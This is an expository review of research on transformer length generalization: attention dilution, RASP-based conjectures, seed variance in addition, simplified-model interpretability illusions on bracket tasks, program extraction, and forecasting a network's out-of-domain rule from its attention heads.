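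Chiang and Cholak trained networks on strings of 10, 30, 100 or 300 symbols and tested them on strings of 1,000. None was perfect, and those trained on 10 symbols did hardly better than guessing. The voting account predicts a similar result, about 62% accuracy on random 1,000-symbol strings, if training at length 10 leaves the first symbol with just enough weight to outvote ten other positions. Chiang and Cholak also found that networks trained on shorter strings gave the first position less weight in the long test strings.

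Their remedy is to multiply every score by log n, the natural logarithm of the input length. A lead of g becomes g log n, and the favored position's weight becomes

n^g / (n^g + n − 1).

With g = 1, the weight stays just above a half at every length. With a larger g it rises toward 1, and with a smaller g it still shrinks as the input grows. The theorem about softmax no longer applies, because the scores now grow with length. With this change, networks trained at all four lengths classified the 1,000-symbol strings perfectly. When networks trained to translate English sentences of up to 20 tokens into Vietnamese were tested only on longer sentences, the change raised their BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when training and test sentences had the same range of lengths.

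### Predicting from the task alone

All of these predictions need measurements from inside a network. A rival approach uses only the task. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Hattie Zhou and colleagues restricted it to operations they expected a transformer to learn easily and called the result RASP-L. A RASP-L program has no loops. It can compare two positions or step to the next one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

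*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a single transformer can produce the correct next symbol at every length, a short RASP-L program can do the same, and the training examples are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

Counting is the simplest example. Given 2 and 5, the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. A short program does this at any length by reading the last number written, stopping if it equals the target and otherwise adding one. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect at 100. The other tasks also followed the conjecture:

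| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | After training up to length 10, median accuracy of 50% at length 60 |
| Copying, no symbol repeated | Yes | After training up to length 40, perfect at length 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 or more |
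| Copying strings of two symbols | No | Failed |
| Addition, ordinary format | No | At chance when 5 or more tokens longer |
| Parity (is the number of 1s odd or even?) | No | At chance when 5 or more tokens longer |

The researchers may have picked convenient tasks for this list, so their experiments that changed a task's format are more persuasive. For parity, they had the network write the parity so far after each 1, with index hints to keep its place. Each step then needs only a short program, and most networks trained on lengths above 35 reached perfect accuracy at length 50.

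For addition, they gave the networks index hints and tested them on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits got these sums right when the answer began with the lowest digit. When the answer began with the highest digit, which requires a much longer program, none generalized until the training data included many more long carries. The conjecture also implies that writing out intermediate steps can hurt performance if no short program produces those steps, and doing so did make networks worse at finding the most frequent symbol.

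The conjecture sets no precise limit on how long a "short" program can be. The "No" listed for some tasks means only that nobody found a suitable program. The conjecture also doesn't describe mechanisms, and Hattie Zhou and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim the trained weights resemble the program.

Training may fail to produce a transformer that solves a task even when one exists. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer by hand that computes parity correctly at every length, but no network learned the task at all under any of the training settings they tried.

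### A test on generated tasks

In *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, Cheng (2025) tested the conjecture on tasks generated by a program, which combined RASP-L operations into 1,382 different tasks on strings of 0s and 1s. Cheng trained networks on 137 of them, chosen for variety in their outputs. The networks' accuracy was almost perfect on short strings but close to 0% on longer ones, and Cheng concluded that the conjecture doesn't hold beyond handpicked tasks.

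Part of the failure was that the networks ended their output at the wrong point. In Cheng's version of the most-frequent-symbol task, the network has to repeat its answer once for every input symbol. Accuracy on inputs of 91–100 symbols was 0%, but it rose to 90% when Cheng fixed the output length in advance. Accuracy was 92% when the network had to write the answer only once, as in the original experiment. Fixing the length made no difference for most of the other tasks.

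These results are weaker evidence against the conjecture than they appear, because the conjecture concerns programs that produce the next symbol from everything written so far. Cheng's programs turn a whole input string into a whole output string, and the shortest possible one returns its input unchanged. But for a transformer that writes one symbol at a time, that task means copying a string built from only two symbols. Hattie Zhou and colleagues had already classed this as hard, because the network must keep track of its exact place in the input. Many of the other generated tasks probably have the same difficulty. The thesis does show that a short description of a task is a poor guide unless it describes the step the network has to carry out.

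### Tasks with a guarantee

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) replaces the informal idea of a short program with a precise one. It uses C-RASP, a language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add, subtract and compare the counts. To check whether brackets balance, for example, a program can count the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. The paper's version for networks with position encodings also allows conditions on nearby positions and on repeating patterns of positions, such as every second one.

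Their main theorem concerns an idealized learner. For each length n, it finds the transformers that match the target rule on every input of up to n/2 symbols and picks one that is close to the simplest by a specific measure. If a C-RASP program computes the rule, then once n is large enough, every transformer chosen this way is also correct on inputs of up to n symbols. This happens because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many underlying procedures, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some length. Once training covers all those lengths, only correct procedures remain.

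They also prove that some tasks lie outside this class. Suppose one person sees the first half of a string and another sees the second half. For any task in the class, the first person can send the second everything needed to compute the network's output in a message whose length grows only with the logarithm of the string's length. Such a message can hold a few counts, but copying an arbitrary string requires sending the whole first half. Copying is therefore outside the class, and so is adding arbitrarily long numbers.

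The experiments matched these results. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150 symbols, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 languages that finite automata can recognize. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs on exactly the 13 languages that have programs.

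One language on which transformers fail uses the symbols a, b and e, and requires the last symbol other than e to be b. A two-state automaton can recognize it, so a task can be unsuitable for a transformer even if it is trivial for an automaton.

Two features of this work limit its use for predicting how a particular network will behave. First, the theory assumes that attention scores grow with log n, as in Chiang and Cholak's remedy, so it sets aside the thinning of attention. Second, the researchers searched for a combination of network size and training settings that did well up to length 100, so the results concern what a well-chosen setup can achieve. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that the guarantees depend on the idealized learner, although tasks outside the class tend to fail in practice.

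### How long the training inputs must be

The theorem doesn't give the length at which generalization begins. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, provide the first estimates. For idealized transformers with one layer, they prove that if two of them give outputs within ε of each other on every input of up to N symbols, their outputs stay within a constant multiple of ε at every length. The required N grows in proportion to the larger of

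2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period of the position encoding, S is the number of different symbols, and τ is how far back the network can tell exact positions apart. With p = 8, halving γ from 1 to 0.5 raises the first expression from 256 to 65,536. Doubling S multiplies the second expression by 64.

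The proof replaces a long string with a short one in which each symbol makes up nearly the same share of the positions that receive attention. A one-layer network responds to these shares, so it behaves almost the same way on both strings, and any behavior on the long string already appears on a short one. Izzo and colleagues use a randomized version of the argument for networks with two layers.

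This result is an exception to the rule that agreement inside a training domain guarantees nothing outside it. If a network and its mechanistic account both belong to a sufficiently restricted class and agree on all short inputs, they must also agree on long ones. However, nobody could check every short input individually, because there are more than 10⁷⁷ binary strings of up to 256 symbols.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of, but cites a proof from the same year that no algorithm can compute, for every C-RASP program, the training length needed to generalize to longer inputs. With finite precision, a bound exists, but it is exponential.

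### The same task with different random seeds

A theory based on the task must make the same prediction for every network that learns it under the same conditions, but Yongchao Zhou and colleagues found that such networks can behave very differently. They trained ten transformers on sums of up to 40 digits, written with the lowest digit first and with index hints. The networks had the same design, saw the same examples in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect on sums of up to 40 digits, but accuracy varied widely on longer sums. The best got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, while two runs in the error analysis scored close to zero.

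The order of the training examples mattered too. Across 15 combinations of three sets of starting weights and five orders, results varied even when the starting weights were the same, though some sets did well in almost any order. Accuracy on long sums also went up and down during training while accuracy on short sums stayed near perfect. A larger network, with 268 million weights instead of 25 million, was no more consistent.

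Some of this variation may come from small differences in reliability. Outside the two runs near zero, more than 90% of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and the errors were about as common with a carry as without one. If a network gets each digit wrong independently 0.02% of the time, it gets about 98% of 100-digit sums completely right. At 1% per digit, it gets only 37% right. The two networks would have nearly the same procedure but very different scores. (The test sums were random, so they reveal little about long carries.)

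Networks with other position encodings failed more systematically. They lost track of where the sum began or ended and stopped writing too early.

The length of the training sums also had a large effect. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not generalize to longer sums at all, while those trained on 20, 30 and 40 digits reached about 25, 45 and 100 digits. The task was the same each time, so predicting what a particular network will do requires inspecting or testing it.

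### Learning longer inputs from a related task

*Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network's behavior on one task can also depend on what else it has learned. The researchers trained small transformers on addition with up to 16 digits, along with two related tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each column without carrying, and marking where the carries occur. Networks trained on addition alone failed soon after 16 digits. With the related tasks, the best networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, though their training included no complete sums that long. Beyond 32 digits, accuracy stayed low.

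Addition did not improve on longer numbers when the second task was to copy the first number of the sum, so longer inputs alone were not enough. If the whole problem were a lack of training at later positions, copying should have helped, because it exposes the network to those positions.

To look for a shared mechanism, Cai and colleagues replaced the output of each of the network's 36 attention heads with its average and recorded how much accuracy dropped on each task. If the same heads matter for both tasks, the drops should follow a similar pattern across heads. At different points in training, these patterns were more similar when performance on the two tasks at long lengths was closer. Comparing attention patterns directly gave the same result for arithmetic but not for string tasks such as copying. For the unrelated pair of tasks, neither measure was related to performance.

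This is evidence that reusing heads accompanies the transfer, but it doesn't establish that the reuse causes it. The researchers also didn't use the measures to predict which new networks would generalize. That would be a useful test, because transfer also varied with the starting weights. Only some of the five networks in each experiment extended the shorter task.

### A transformer without these weaknesses

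Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, designed a transformer that avoids both thinning attention and untrained positions. One version has only 280 adjustable weights and evaluates logical expressions such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). It applies the same layer repeatedly:

1. Count the brackets to find how deeply each symbol is nested, and select the innermost expressions. In the example, these are (1 or 0) and (not 0).
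2. Within each selected expression, add up the vectors of its symbols at the position of the operator.
3. Look up the result and put it in place of the expression. Both parts of the example become 1, which leaves (1 and 1).
4. Repeat until no brackets remain. The example takes two rounds.

The network computes nesting depth from the input, so it needs no table of positions. It processes each expression separately and without softmax, so distant symbols can't dilute the attention. After each round, its internal values return to exact codes for symbols, so small errors don't build up. Ito and colleagues prove that the network with hand-set weights is correct for expressions of any length and depth.

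They then trained networks of this design from random starting weights on expressions with one or two levels of nesting. Nine out of ten learned the logical task, and all ten learned a version that used arithmetic modulo 10. The successful networks were right on every test expression from 3 to 30 levels deep. The researchers gave the same training to standard transformers that also apply one layer repeatedly, and specified how many rounds to run. At three levels, these transformers scored between 50% and 61% on the logical task, where guessing gives 50%.

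The design achieves this by taking much of the solution as given. Every expression must have complete and correct brackets, so the network never has to infer the structure. The order of values within an expression must not matter, which rules out subtraction, and an operator can take at most three values. The method simplifies separate local expressions, so it doesn't directly support long addition with carries.

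The proof applies to the weights set by hand. The trained networks learned the same rule for counting brackets, but their attention weights often differed from those in the proof, so the evidence that these networks are correct comes from the tests up to 30 levels.

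## Simplified versions of a transformer tested on deeper brackets

Few trained transformers are simple enough for anyone to read a procedure from the weights, so researchers usually simplify part of the network, for example by plotting its vectors in two dimensions, and interpret the simpler version. If they build that version as a working network, called a simplified model, they can run it and the original on any input and count how often the two agree. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) did this for transformers that complete strings of brackets.

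### How the bracket network works

The strings contain 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. Friedman and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on 200,000 such strings, none longer than 512 symbols. The networks predict each next symbol, but the test counts only closing brackets that come at least ten places after their opening bracket. A prediction is correct if the network ranks the right type of closing bracket above the other 19, so random guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

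The trained networks resemble a procedure that other researchers had written by hand:

1. The first layer's head spreads its attention over the whole string so far, and opening and closing brackets contribute opposite values. In the hand-written version these are +1 and −1. After ([] their average is 1/3, which is the current depth (1) divided by the number of symbols (3).
2. The rest of the first layer turns this number into a vector that represents the depth.
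3. The second layer's head attends to the latest opening bracket at the current depth. After ([] that is the round one, so the next closing bracket must be round too.

The match is inexact because the trained first-layer head gives extra weight to the start of the string and passes on values that also encode bracket type and position.

This verbal description of the procedure includes no depth limit, so it implies perfect accuracy on strings of any depth, but the networks scored about 75% on strings nested up to 20 levels. The simplified models are a way to test whether a more detailed description predicts the networks' accuracy better.

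### Three simplifications of one attention head

All three simplifications change the second layer's attention head. For each position, the head computes a query and a key, each a vector of 32 numbers. The attention score from one position to another is the dot product of the first position's query and the second position's key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point in the same direction.

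In the first method, projection, Friedman and colleagues kept only the part of each key and query that lies along the first few directions found by singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of a set of vectors they account for. The second method sorts the keys and the queries into clusters with k-means and replaces each vector with the center of its cluster, much as automaton extraction does with the states of a recurrent network. The third, hard attention, leaves the keys and queries unchanged but gives all the attention weight to the position with the highest score.

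Friedman and colleagues computed the projection directions and cluster centers from 1,000 training strings, so those two simplifications depend on training data, while hard attention does not. Hard attention suits this network because the second layer already puts nearly all its weight on one bracket, but it would not suit every network that learns the task. According to *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), a transformer can close brackets correctly with nearly uniform attention, even beyond its training distribution.

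### Results by test set

Friedman and colleagues compared the models on test sets of 20,000 strings each. Some strings have the same arrangement of opening and closing brackets as a training string but use different bracket types, some have new arrangements, and some are nested more deeply than the training strings.

| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Projection to four dimensions | Hard attention |
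|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements | Perfect | Same prediction nearly always | Close match |
| New arrangements, up to ten levels | Almost perfect | Considerably less agreement | Close match |
| More than ten levels | About 75% | Considerably less agreement | Weaker match, slightly more accurate than the original |

Clustering, like projection, made the network look worse at generalizing than it was, while hard attention made it look slightly better.

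The result in the middle row is more surprising than it looks, because strings with new arrangements are inside the training domain. Friedman and colleagues treat the familiar arrangements as the in-distribution test, but those strings have at most 30 symbols and are much shorter than typical training strings. Long arrangements almost never repeat, since even 30 symbols allow nearly 10 million arrangements if depth is unlimited. When Friedman and colleagues drew fresh strings the same way as the training data, the results were nearly identical to those for long strings with new arrangements.

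The four-dimensional model therefore fails on ordinary inputs, but the failure does not show on the familiar strings because they are unusually easy. The 1,000 strings used to compute the directions came from the training data, so they were the right kind of string. Only the last row tests behavior outside the training domain.

### Why one simplification errs low and the other high

Projection keeps the features that account for most of the keys and queries, which are not always the features that determine the answer. One prominent direction in this network encodes whether the depth is odd or even. This helps because the correct bracket is always an even number of places back, but it can't distinguish depth 6 from depth 4 or 8. On short strings with new arrangements, the simplified models tended to attend to a position an even number of places before the correct one. With 20 bracket types,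 a bracket at the wrong depth usually has the wrong type.

The original network makes some of these mistakes too. When it fails on deep strings, it often attends to a bracket two levels too high or too low. An eight-dimensional projection reproduces this pattern at depths up to ten, so it helps explain the network's errors there. But the projection does badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeds.

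In plots of the main directions, the deeper levels lie roughly where expected but are less clearly separated. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the network may use additional directions to tell them apart. A calculation based on strings with at most ten levels would not necessarily keep those directions. They offered this explanation after seeing the results, and acknowledge that they could not predict where the deeper levels would fall because they had not reverse-engineered the earlier layer.

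Hard attention errs in the other direction, sometimes answering correctly where the original network fails. The original can give its highest score to the right bracket and still answer wrongly, because the smaller weights on the other brackets can add up to more than the weight on the right one. This can happen on longer inputs, where attention is spread over more brackets. Hard attention avoids the error by giving the right bracket all the weight in these cases. The improvement was largest at greater depths and where the original attended to the correct place, as this explanation implies.

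Hard attention raised accuracy only slightly, so this dilution probably explains a small share of the original model's errors. In most of the other errors, the wrong bracket must receive the highest score. Because the hard-attention model is more accurate than the original, it is a worse description of the original. The same is true of automata that classify strings better than the recurrent networks they were extracted from.

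### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the projection test on larger transformers that predict the next character in code, with four layers and four heads per layer. They trained the models on about 202,000 Java functions with brackets nested up to three levels, then tested them on more deeply nested Java functions and on functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only characters that the original model predicted correctly.

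Agreement was consistently lower on the new languages than on Java, but deeper nesting made no visible difference. In real code the surrounding text often indicates which bracket comes next, so a network depends less on counting levels exactly.

The gap between Java and the other languages also depended on what the network was predicting. It was small for spaces and Java keywords, and larger for closing brackets and for names that had already appeared in the function. On repeated names, projecting one head's keys and queries from 64 to 16 dimensions cut agreement to 75% on Java and 61% on new languages. This appears to be an induction head, a common mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Copying requires finding one exact place, which may be why its agreement fell most when the vectors lost detail.

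The gap does not appear in every test. In a third experiment, transformers translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The verb "jump" appeared in training only as an isolated word. Models simplified by projection or clustering matched the original as well on new combinations with "jump" as on familiar ones. On outputs longer than any in training, there was a small but consistent gap.

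### Restoring the discarded detail

These results are evidence against relying on a low-dimensional plot or a set of clusters to predict a network's behavior on new inputs. The plots can still be accurate about what they show, and the bracket networks do encode depth and its parity. One could reply that the simplification is at fault, and that a more faithful account would keep the detail that projection discards.

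*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reply. It studies circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behavior. In one task, the language model GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "Katie and Vanessa met, and Vanessa gave a book to" with the name that appeared only once. A well-known circuit for this task, found by hand, almost always agrees with the model when the model is right. But on a test set of 26,000 sentences, it reproduced only 14.2% of the model's 225 errors. Restoring 63 omitted contributions from attention heads at particular positions raised this to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

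The larger circuit reproduced about 137 more errors but lost about 106 correct answers, so its overall fidelity hardly changed. Averaging over all inputs would have almost completely hidden the importance of the omitted parts.

But Zhang and colleagues chose what to restore using other sentences that the model got wrong, which were of the same kind as the test sentences. The equivalent for deeper brackets would be to compute the directions from deeper strings. Friedman and colleagues expect this to narrow the gap in some cases, but it requires running the network on the kind of input whose outcome the account should predict. Keeping every direction avoids this problem but makes the account as complicated as the network.

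Keeping more components is not always better either. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits found by standard methods carry over poorly to new kinds of data. It also reports that a method that discards components whose importance is not robust produces smaller circuits that carry over better.

Hard attention is an easier case for the reply, because it is clear what the simplification left out. An account that includes the size of the scores, as well as which position scores highest, can allow for the attention to other brackets. Those scores come from the network's weights, so they can be included without first seeing its answers on deep strings. Predicting the scores at depths the network has never processed is still hard.

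*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) identifies the mechanism behind a language model's correct answers on familiar inputs, then checks whether the model uses the same mechanism on each new input and predicts a correct answer if it does. This could be a useful warning system, but the check requires running the model on the new input, so it doesn't forecast from the mechanism alone which inputs will fail.

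### Programs extracted from ordinary transformers

If an account takes the form of a complete program, anyone can run it on a longer input and compare its output with the network's. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, extract such programs from normally trained transformers. Several of them also worked on the theorem about C-RASP and length generalization. Their method has three steps:

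1. Rewrite the network as a program in a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can stand in for layer normalization, a step that rescales each position's vector according to how spread out its numbers are.
2. Delete the parts that hardly affect the output. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent symbol, this reduced 16,201,616 lines to 3.
3. Where possible, replace the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations, such as "attend to the previous position".

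An extraction succeeds if the program and the network give identical answers on at least 90% of inputs. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. The best networks generalized on 8 of 11 algorithmic tasks and 14 of 17 formal languages. Extraction succeeded for all eight of those tasks and nine of those 14 languages. It succeeded for none of the six tasks and languages where even the best network failed on longer inputs. This fits the conjecture of Hattie Zhou and colleagues that transformers generalize on tasks with short programs.

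One program handles a single type of bracket nested up to four levels. It computes what share of the symbols so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start-of-string marker. Another opening bracket may follow if the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by fewer than four, and the string may end if the two counts are equal. Because the start marker occurs exactly once, its share lets the program detect a difference of four.

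Huang and colleagues worked out these conditions from sample inputs to a part of the network that they had not replaced with simple operations. The conditions hold at every length, but one extra bracket changes the shares less as the string grows, so at some length the unreplaced part may fail to detect it. The network got every string of up to 100 symbols right and 98.3% of those with 101 to 150. The test strings were longer than the training strings but no deeper, because the target rule allows at most four levels.

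Huang and colleagues compared the program with the network on longer inputs, but they had also used inputs of up to 150 symbols to decide what to delete, so the agreement is partly a result of fitting. The 90% agreement threshold also applies to all lengths together. If lengths are evenly spread, a program could disagree with the network on 30% of inputs in the longest third and still pass.

In a smaller experiment that comes closer to a real test, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 symbols but did badly on the longest inputs, and repeated the pruning using only inputs of up to 50 symbols. The pruning worked for three networks, but the resulting programs do not match the networks on longer inputs, because layer normalization, which a fixed operation can replace on short inputs, starts to matter on long ones. As with the bracket projections, the simplification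 removed something that had little effect on the inputs used to check it.

*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) adapts the method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers. Moore machines are finite automata that can have more than two possible outputs. The extraction starts with short strings and moves to longer ones. Adriaensen and Maene compared the extracted machine with the network on strings of 100 symbols, about three times the training length of 32.

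For six simple languages, the extracted machine agreed with the network over the last ten positions as often as the network was correct. On a language about moving between three squares, for example, both figures were 95.0%. They matched because the machine was exactly the target automaton in 17 of the 18 runs, so it disagreed with the network wherever the network was wrong. On parity, which the networks did not learn to extend beyond the training length, agreement was 49.6%, no better than guessing.

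*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) reports extraction accuracy of around 90% for languages that the transformer had learned imperfectly. Its method trains a recurrent network to imitate the transformer, then extracts an automaton from the recurrent network. Adriaensen and Maene object that the automaton therefore describes the recurrent network rather than the transformer.

### Networks designed to become programs

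Other studies change the transformer's design so that the trained network can be converted into code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) introduced a design that makes discrete choices, such as which single position to read, but networks of this kind can struggle to learn tasks with longer inputs. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extract short Python programs from a related design. On each task's test set, the programs were perfectly accurate for most of the whole-number tasks and 98% accurate for balanced brackets. The main experiments do not separately compare the program and the network on longer inputs. Zhang and colleagues note that tasks which combine information from many positions may need more layers as the input grows, which is a reason to expect failures at some length.

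Converting a network's choices to discrete ones can also change its behavior. During training, these networks mix several options and gradually settle on one. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) describes an addition network that got 90.5% of whole answers right while it was still mixing options, but the program extracted at that point got only 14.2% right. By contrast, hard attention made the bracket network slightly more accurate.

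Lee and colleagues also found a program that made no errors on its sampled test but failed on other inputs from the training domain. The program takes a list of up to seven values and outputs how often each one occurs. Given seven copies of 4, it counts them correctly but outputs 6. A reader could have predicted this error from the code alone, because the program has no label for 7, which was never a required answer in the training examples.

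Another network for the same task, tested on all 335,922 possible lists, made 42 errors, all on lists in which some value appeared six or seven times. Only six lists consist of seven identical values, so at least 36 of the errors had a cause other than the missing label. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with high counts, five retrained networks answered every list correctly. The researchers did not test lists of more than seven values.

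## Telling apart networks that agree on the training domain

Networks that are perfect on the same training domain can follow different rules outside it. Their answers within the domain cannot show which rule each network will follow, but their internals might. If activations on training-domain inputs differ according to that rule, researchers can predict a network's behavior outside the domain without testing it there.

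### Two rules for brackets

Li and colleagues designed their study of 270 small transformers to test this possibility. Each network reads a string of brackets and accepts or rejects it. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

- Equal counts: accept the string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Proper nesting: accept the string if the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

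The training set contained 200,000 strings of 2 to 40 brackets. Half satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither. The out-of-domain strings also had at most 40 brackets, but they had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets without being properly nested.

One such string is ))((())(, which has four brackets of each kind. Its depth at any position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.

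| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ) | ) | ( | ( | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Depth | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Violation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

A violation is any position where the depth is below zero. The equal-counts rule accepts this string because its depth ends at zero, while the nesting rule rejects it because it has four violations.

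Every string in the out-of-domain test set is like this, so a network that follows the nesting rule rejects them all, while one that follows the equal-counts rule accepts them all. A network's nesting score is the share of these strings that it rejects.

### Which rules the networks followed

Although all 270 networks were nearly perfect on in-domain strings, their nesting scores ranged from 0% to 100%. Sixty-six networks accepted every out-of-domain string. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, and only three rejected them all.

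The number of layers made a large difference. Of the 66 networks that accepted everything, 61 had one layer, none had two and five had three. The way attention works helps explain this, because a first-layer head's score for a position depends on the symbol there and its place in the string, but not on the brackets before it. A head can attend by depth only if an earlier layer has computed the depth, as in the networks that complete brackets.

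Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed a third rule on the out-of-domain strings, accepting any string that begins with an opening bracket. These examples show how the three rules differ:

| String | Equal counts | Proper nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| ((() | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| ))((())( | Accept | Reject | Reject |
|)( | Accept | Reject | Accept |

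The second string is of a kind that occurs in training, where these networks don't use the first-symbol rule. Their nesting scores were about 55%, because about 55% of the test strings begin with a closing bracket. (The share is above half because some strings that begin with an opening bracket are properly nested, and the test set leaves those out.)

All 18 were trained without weight decay, and they make up 60% of the one-layer networks trained that way. Most one-layer networks seem to go through a first-symbol phase during training, but none of those trained with weight decay ended in it. A forecast based on either of the two intended rules would be wrong about these 18 networks.

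The remaining 158 networks scored above 0% and below 90%. Some came close to one of the rules, but others followed no simple rule that anyone has identified. Part of the variation comes from random seeds, as in the networks trained on long addition. Networks that settled on proper nesting often did so long after mastering the familiar strings, so high accuracy in the training domain does not show that a network's behavior elsewhere has stopped changing.

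### Heads that track violations

To forecast the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the end-of-string marker, where the network gives its verdict. They looked for two kinds of head:

- A violation-detecting head gives more weight to violations than to other positions.
- A sign-matching head favors violations if the string ends below depth zero, and favors the other positions if it ends at zero or above.

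A head qualifies if it shows the pattern on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Among familiar strings, only unbalanced ones can contain both, since a properly nested string has no violations. A network can reject those strings just by comparing the two counts. A head that tracks where the depth falls below zero therefore has information that is needed for the nesting rule but not for the equal-counts rule.

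Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one such head had nesting scores above 50%. Of all the networks with scores that high, 68% had such a head. Many of the remaining 32% may follow the nesting rule without a recognizable head, since transformers can also process brackets with nearly uniform attention. When Li and colleagues instead classified the heads by their behavior on out-of-domain strings, the two figures fell to 94% and 53%, so using the new strings did not improve the predictions.

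The cutoff of 50% is generous, because a network that rejects 60% of the strings counts as following the nesting rule. The figures also come from the same networks that Li and colleagues had used to study the heads. The revised version of their paper adds a test on held-out networks, using only information from the training domain. It compares three predictors:

- The first is the presence of violation-tracking heads.
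- The second is a statistical model based on five simple measures of attention from the familiar strings, such as the largest weight and the share of weight on the last tenth of the string. It requires no idea of what a violation is.
- The third ignores the internals and uses only the hyperparameters, meaning the number of layers, the width and the amount of weight decay.

Each score below is the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

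| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks with an unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Violation-tracking heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five attention measures | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When similar networks with known behavior are available, a new network's hyperparameters predict its rule better than its heads do, so there is no need to look inside it. When the combination of hyperparameters is unfamiliar, they are almost useless, but the network's internals still give some information. However, the internals' score of 0.73 is far from reliable, and it was calculated from only the six of nine combinations that contained both kinds of network.

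The heads also help distinguish networks trained with the same depth and weight decay. For every combination of these settings where two- or three-layer networks had varied outcomes, the median nesting score of networks without a violation-tracking head was no higher than the bottom quartile of those with one.

The simple attention measures did slightly better than the heads, so a forecaster can use attention without identifying the mechanism. The heads are easier to interpret, since they suggest why a network might follow the nesting rule.

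### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Each had six layers and about 19 million weights, and they differed essentially only in random seed. Two rules again fit the training data. One is to move the first auxiliary verb (a word such as "does" or "doesn't") to the front, and the other is to move the main clause's auxiliary there.

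In the training sentences, the first auxiliary always belongs to the main clause, so both rules give the same questions. But for a sentence such as "My dog who doesn't sing does dance," the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 networks were perfect on familiar sentences.

An attention head counts as telltale here if it is in the first three layers and gives the main clause's auxiliary more than 20% of its attention when the network starts to write the question, in at least 80% of the familiar sentences. Fifty-nine networks had such a head. Of those, 76% favored the main-clause rule on the new sentences, and 85% of all the networks that favored this rule had a telltale head.

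These figures imply that 53 of the 79 networks favored the main-clause rule, so always forecasting that rule would have been right 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for forecasting from the heads. On the ranking measure used for the bracket networks, the heads scored 0.76 and the five attention measures 0.72. The internals therefore carry some information even when the design and training settings are identical, but a yes-or-no forecast from the heads is only a little better than always choosing the more common rule.

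### What happens when the heads are removed

The question networks do not seem to depend on the heads that indicate which rule they favor. Li and colleagues ablated these heads by making them spread their attention evenly. This changed accuracy on the new sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 networks still scored perfectly on familiar sentences.

Ablating attention in the bracket networks gave a stranger result. Networks with violation-detecting heads became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected if the heads help. Networks with sign-matching heads became better at it, even though networks with such heads also tend to have high nesting scores. This happened whether Li and colleagues flattened attention in all heads together, flattened it in one head at a time, or replaced each head's attention pattern with its average.

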